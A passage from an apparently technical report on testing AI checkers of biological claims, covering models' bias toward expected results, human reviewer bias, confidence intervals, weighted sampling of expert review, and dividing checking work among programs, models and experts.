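GPT-5.6 Sol's increase of 12.5 points was not statistically significant (*p* = 0.21), but the interval runs from −4 to 29 points, so the test doesn't rule out a sizable effect on that model too. Among four other models, Claude Sonnet 5 rose from 0% to 69%, Claude Opus 4.8 from 31% to 79%, GPT-5.6 Terra from 27% to 60%, and GPT-5.5 from 13% to 31%. The effect isn't limited to one company's models, though GPT-5.6 Terra and GPT-5.5 solved only 73% of the puzzles even when the constraints were stated directly.

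The sentence about paired experiments raised Claude Opus 5's success rate by 48 points (interval 31 to 65) but made no clear difference to GPT-5.6 Sol. This suggests that part of Claude's difficulty was identifying which reports to compare. The researchers saw only the final answers, so they couldn't confirm this. A lab could still try asking a checker to list the comparable experiments before it gives a verdict.

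Favoring expected biology was an error in these puzzles, because the instructions allowed for one faulty comparison and the expected answer conflicted with two constraints. Elsewhere it is often reasonable, since a surprising report is more likely to be a mistake. The reports were artificial. GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the tested models, helped write the experiments, and a model supplied the "expected" directions, which were not independently validated. Each model answered each version of each puzzle only once.

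Human experts show a related bias. Emerson and colleagues sent peer reviewers one of two versions of an invented paper, identical except that one reported a positive result and the other no difference. More than 200 reviewers took part, and each version contained five planted errors, according to Science News' *Journal bias*. Global Family Doctor's *Positive outcome bias in peer review of journal submissions* reports that reviewers found an average of 0.85 errors in the no-difference version and 0.41 in the positive one. That is 17% and 8% of the planted errors. Reviewers also scored the positive version's methods higher (8.24 against 7.53), although the methods sections were the same.

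*Peer review and the publication process* cites research by Mahoney in which reviewers tended to accept papers that confirmed established theories. This is more relevant than evidence about positive results, which aren't necessarily expected. These studies didn't give people the puzzles that the models solved, so it's unclear whether experts favor expected claims more or less than models do. A test for any checker, human or AI, should therefore include surprising claims that are true and expected-sounding claims that are false.

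### How precise the measurements are

The audit of GeneAgent found 122 of 132 verdicts correct, or 92%, but the true share could be somewhat higher or lower. The Wilson formula gives a 95% confidence interval for a proportion *p* measured on *n* claims, with *z* = 1.96:

(*p* + *z*²/2*n* ± *z*√(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + *z*²/4*n*²)) / (1 + *z*²/*n*)

For GeneAgent, the interval is about 87% to 96%. For PanCanBench, where 30 of 31 faulty answers were caught, the same formula gives about 84% to 99%. If a checker catches 80% of planted errors, the interval is 61% to 91% with 25 planted errors, 71% to 87% with 100, and 76% to 84% with 400.

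Even these intervals can be too narrow, because the formula assumes the claims are independent. GeneAgent's 132 claims came from only ten gene sets, and one misleading database record could cause several wrong verdicts in the same set. Zubeldia and colleagues dealt with a similar problem by calculating their intervals from repeated random samples of whole papers instead of individual errors.

Experts rarely have time to review every claim, so it makes sense to check a larger share of those that could do the most harm. The results then need weighting to correct for the uneven sampling. Suppose 100 of 1,000 claims affect the choice of a drug, and the other 900 are routine. An expert reviews all of the first group and finds 20 false, then reviews a random 90 of the second and finds 3 false. Each routine claim reviewed represents 10, so the estimate is 20 + 30 = 50 false claims, or 5%. Dividing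 23 by 190 would give 12%, which is too high because drug-choice claims are overrepresented among those reviewed.

A report on a checker should state at least the following:

- the model, instructions, tools and reference standard, with versions and dates
- how the designers chose the claims and planted the errors, and who knew which were false
- sensitivity for each type and difficulty of error, and specificity, with the counts and confidence intervals
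- how well the experts agreed before they discussed their verdicts
- how many claims the checker abstained on, and how the score treats them

How "uncertain" answers are counted can change the result considerably. If a checker flags 70 of 100 false claims, passes 10 and answers "uncertain" on 20, its sensitivity is 70% when all 100 claims are counted and 87.5% when the uncertain ones are left out.

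### Dividing the work

Programs, models and experts fail in different ways, so each should do the part of the work it does best:

| Who checks | Main tasks | What to pass on |
|---|---|---|
| Programs | Match names to database identifiers, look up references, recalculate numbers | Names with several matches, references with no match |
| Models | Split text into claims, find papers, compare each claim with its source | Claims with missing, conflicting or surprising evidence |
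| Experts | Label test claims, judge interpretations, review high-risk claims | Claims that only new data can settle |

Programs are most reliable when the rule they check is exact. *sciwrite-lint* (2026) describes a program that looks for errors in scientific manuscripts. In a test on 30 papers, 17 of them from bioRxiv, it caught 67 of 68 planted citation and cross-reference errors with no false alarms. All 68 were broken links within the text. When the full system also searched databases for the papers' real references, another model judged 60% of a sample of its warnings to be false, mostly because of poor title matching.

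Adding a second model may not help much with difficult claims. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026) tested systems in which a cheap model passed its least certain verdicts to a more expensive one. These systems saved money but were at most 2.7 percentage points more accurate than the best single model, because the models tended to make the same mistakes. The tasks included grading essays and chatbot replies, but not checking biology. Still, giving a doubtful claim to a person or to a model with better evidence is probably more useful than asking another model the same question.

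A second expert may add more than a second model. In *Artificial Intelligence Can Match Domain Experts in Evidence Extraction and Critical Appraisal* (2026), experts and models assessed papers on microbes that may cause cancer. The models mostly named the same limitations as each other, while different experts named different, complementary ones.

Non-experts can sometimes do the first round of checking. Wysocka and colleagues had them remove answers that were garbled or off topic, which cut the number of answers specialists had to read by 33% in one task and 46% in another. Those answers came from models such as GPT-2 and early versions of ChatGPT. Current models rarely write garbled text, so the same filter would save specialists much less reading.

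In the 1,000-claim example, an expert who spends ten minutes on each claim would need about 167 hours to review all of them, but only 21 hours to review the 125 that the checker flagged. That review can clear the 45 false alarms but can't catch the 20 false claims that the checker passed. The expert should therefore also review any passed claims that could do serious harm, along with a random sample of the rest. Any false claims found this way are good candidates for the next set of planted errors, because they come from real text and the checker has already missed them.
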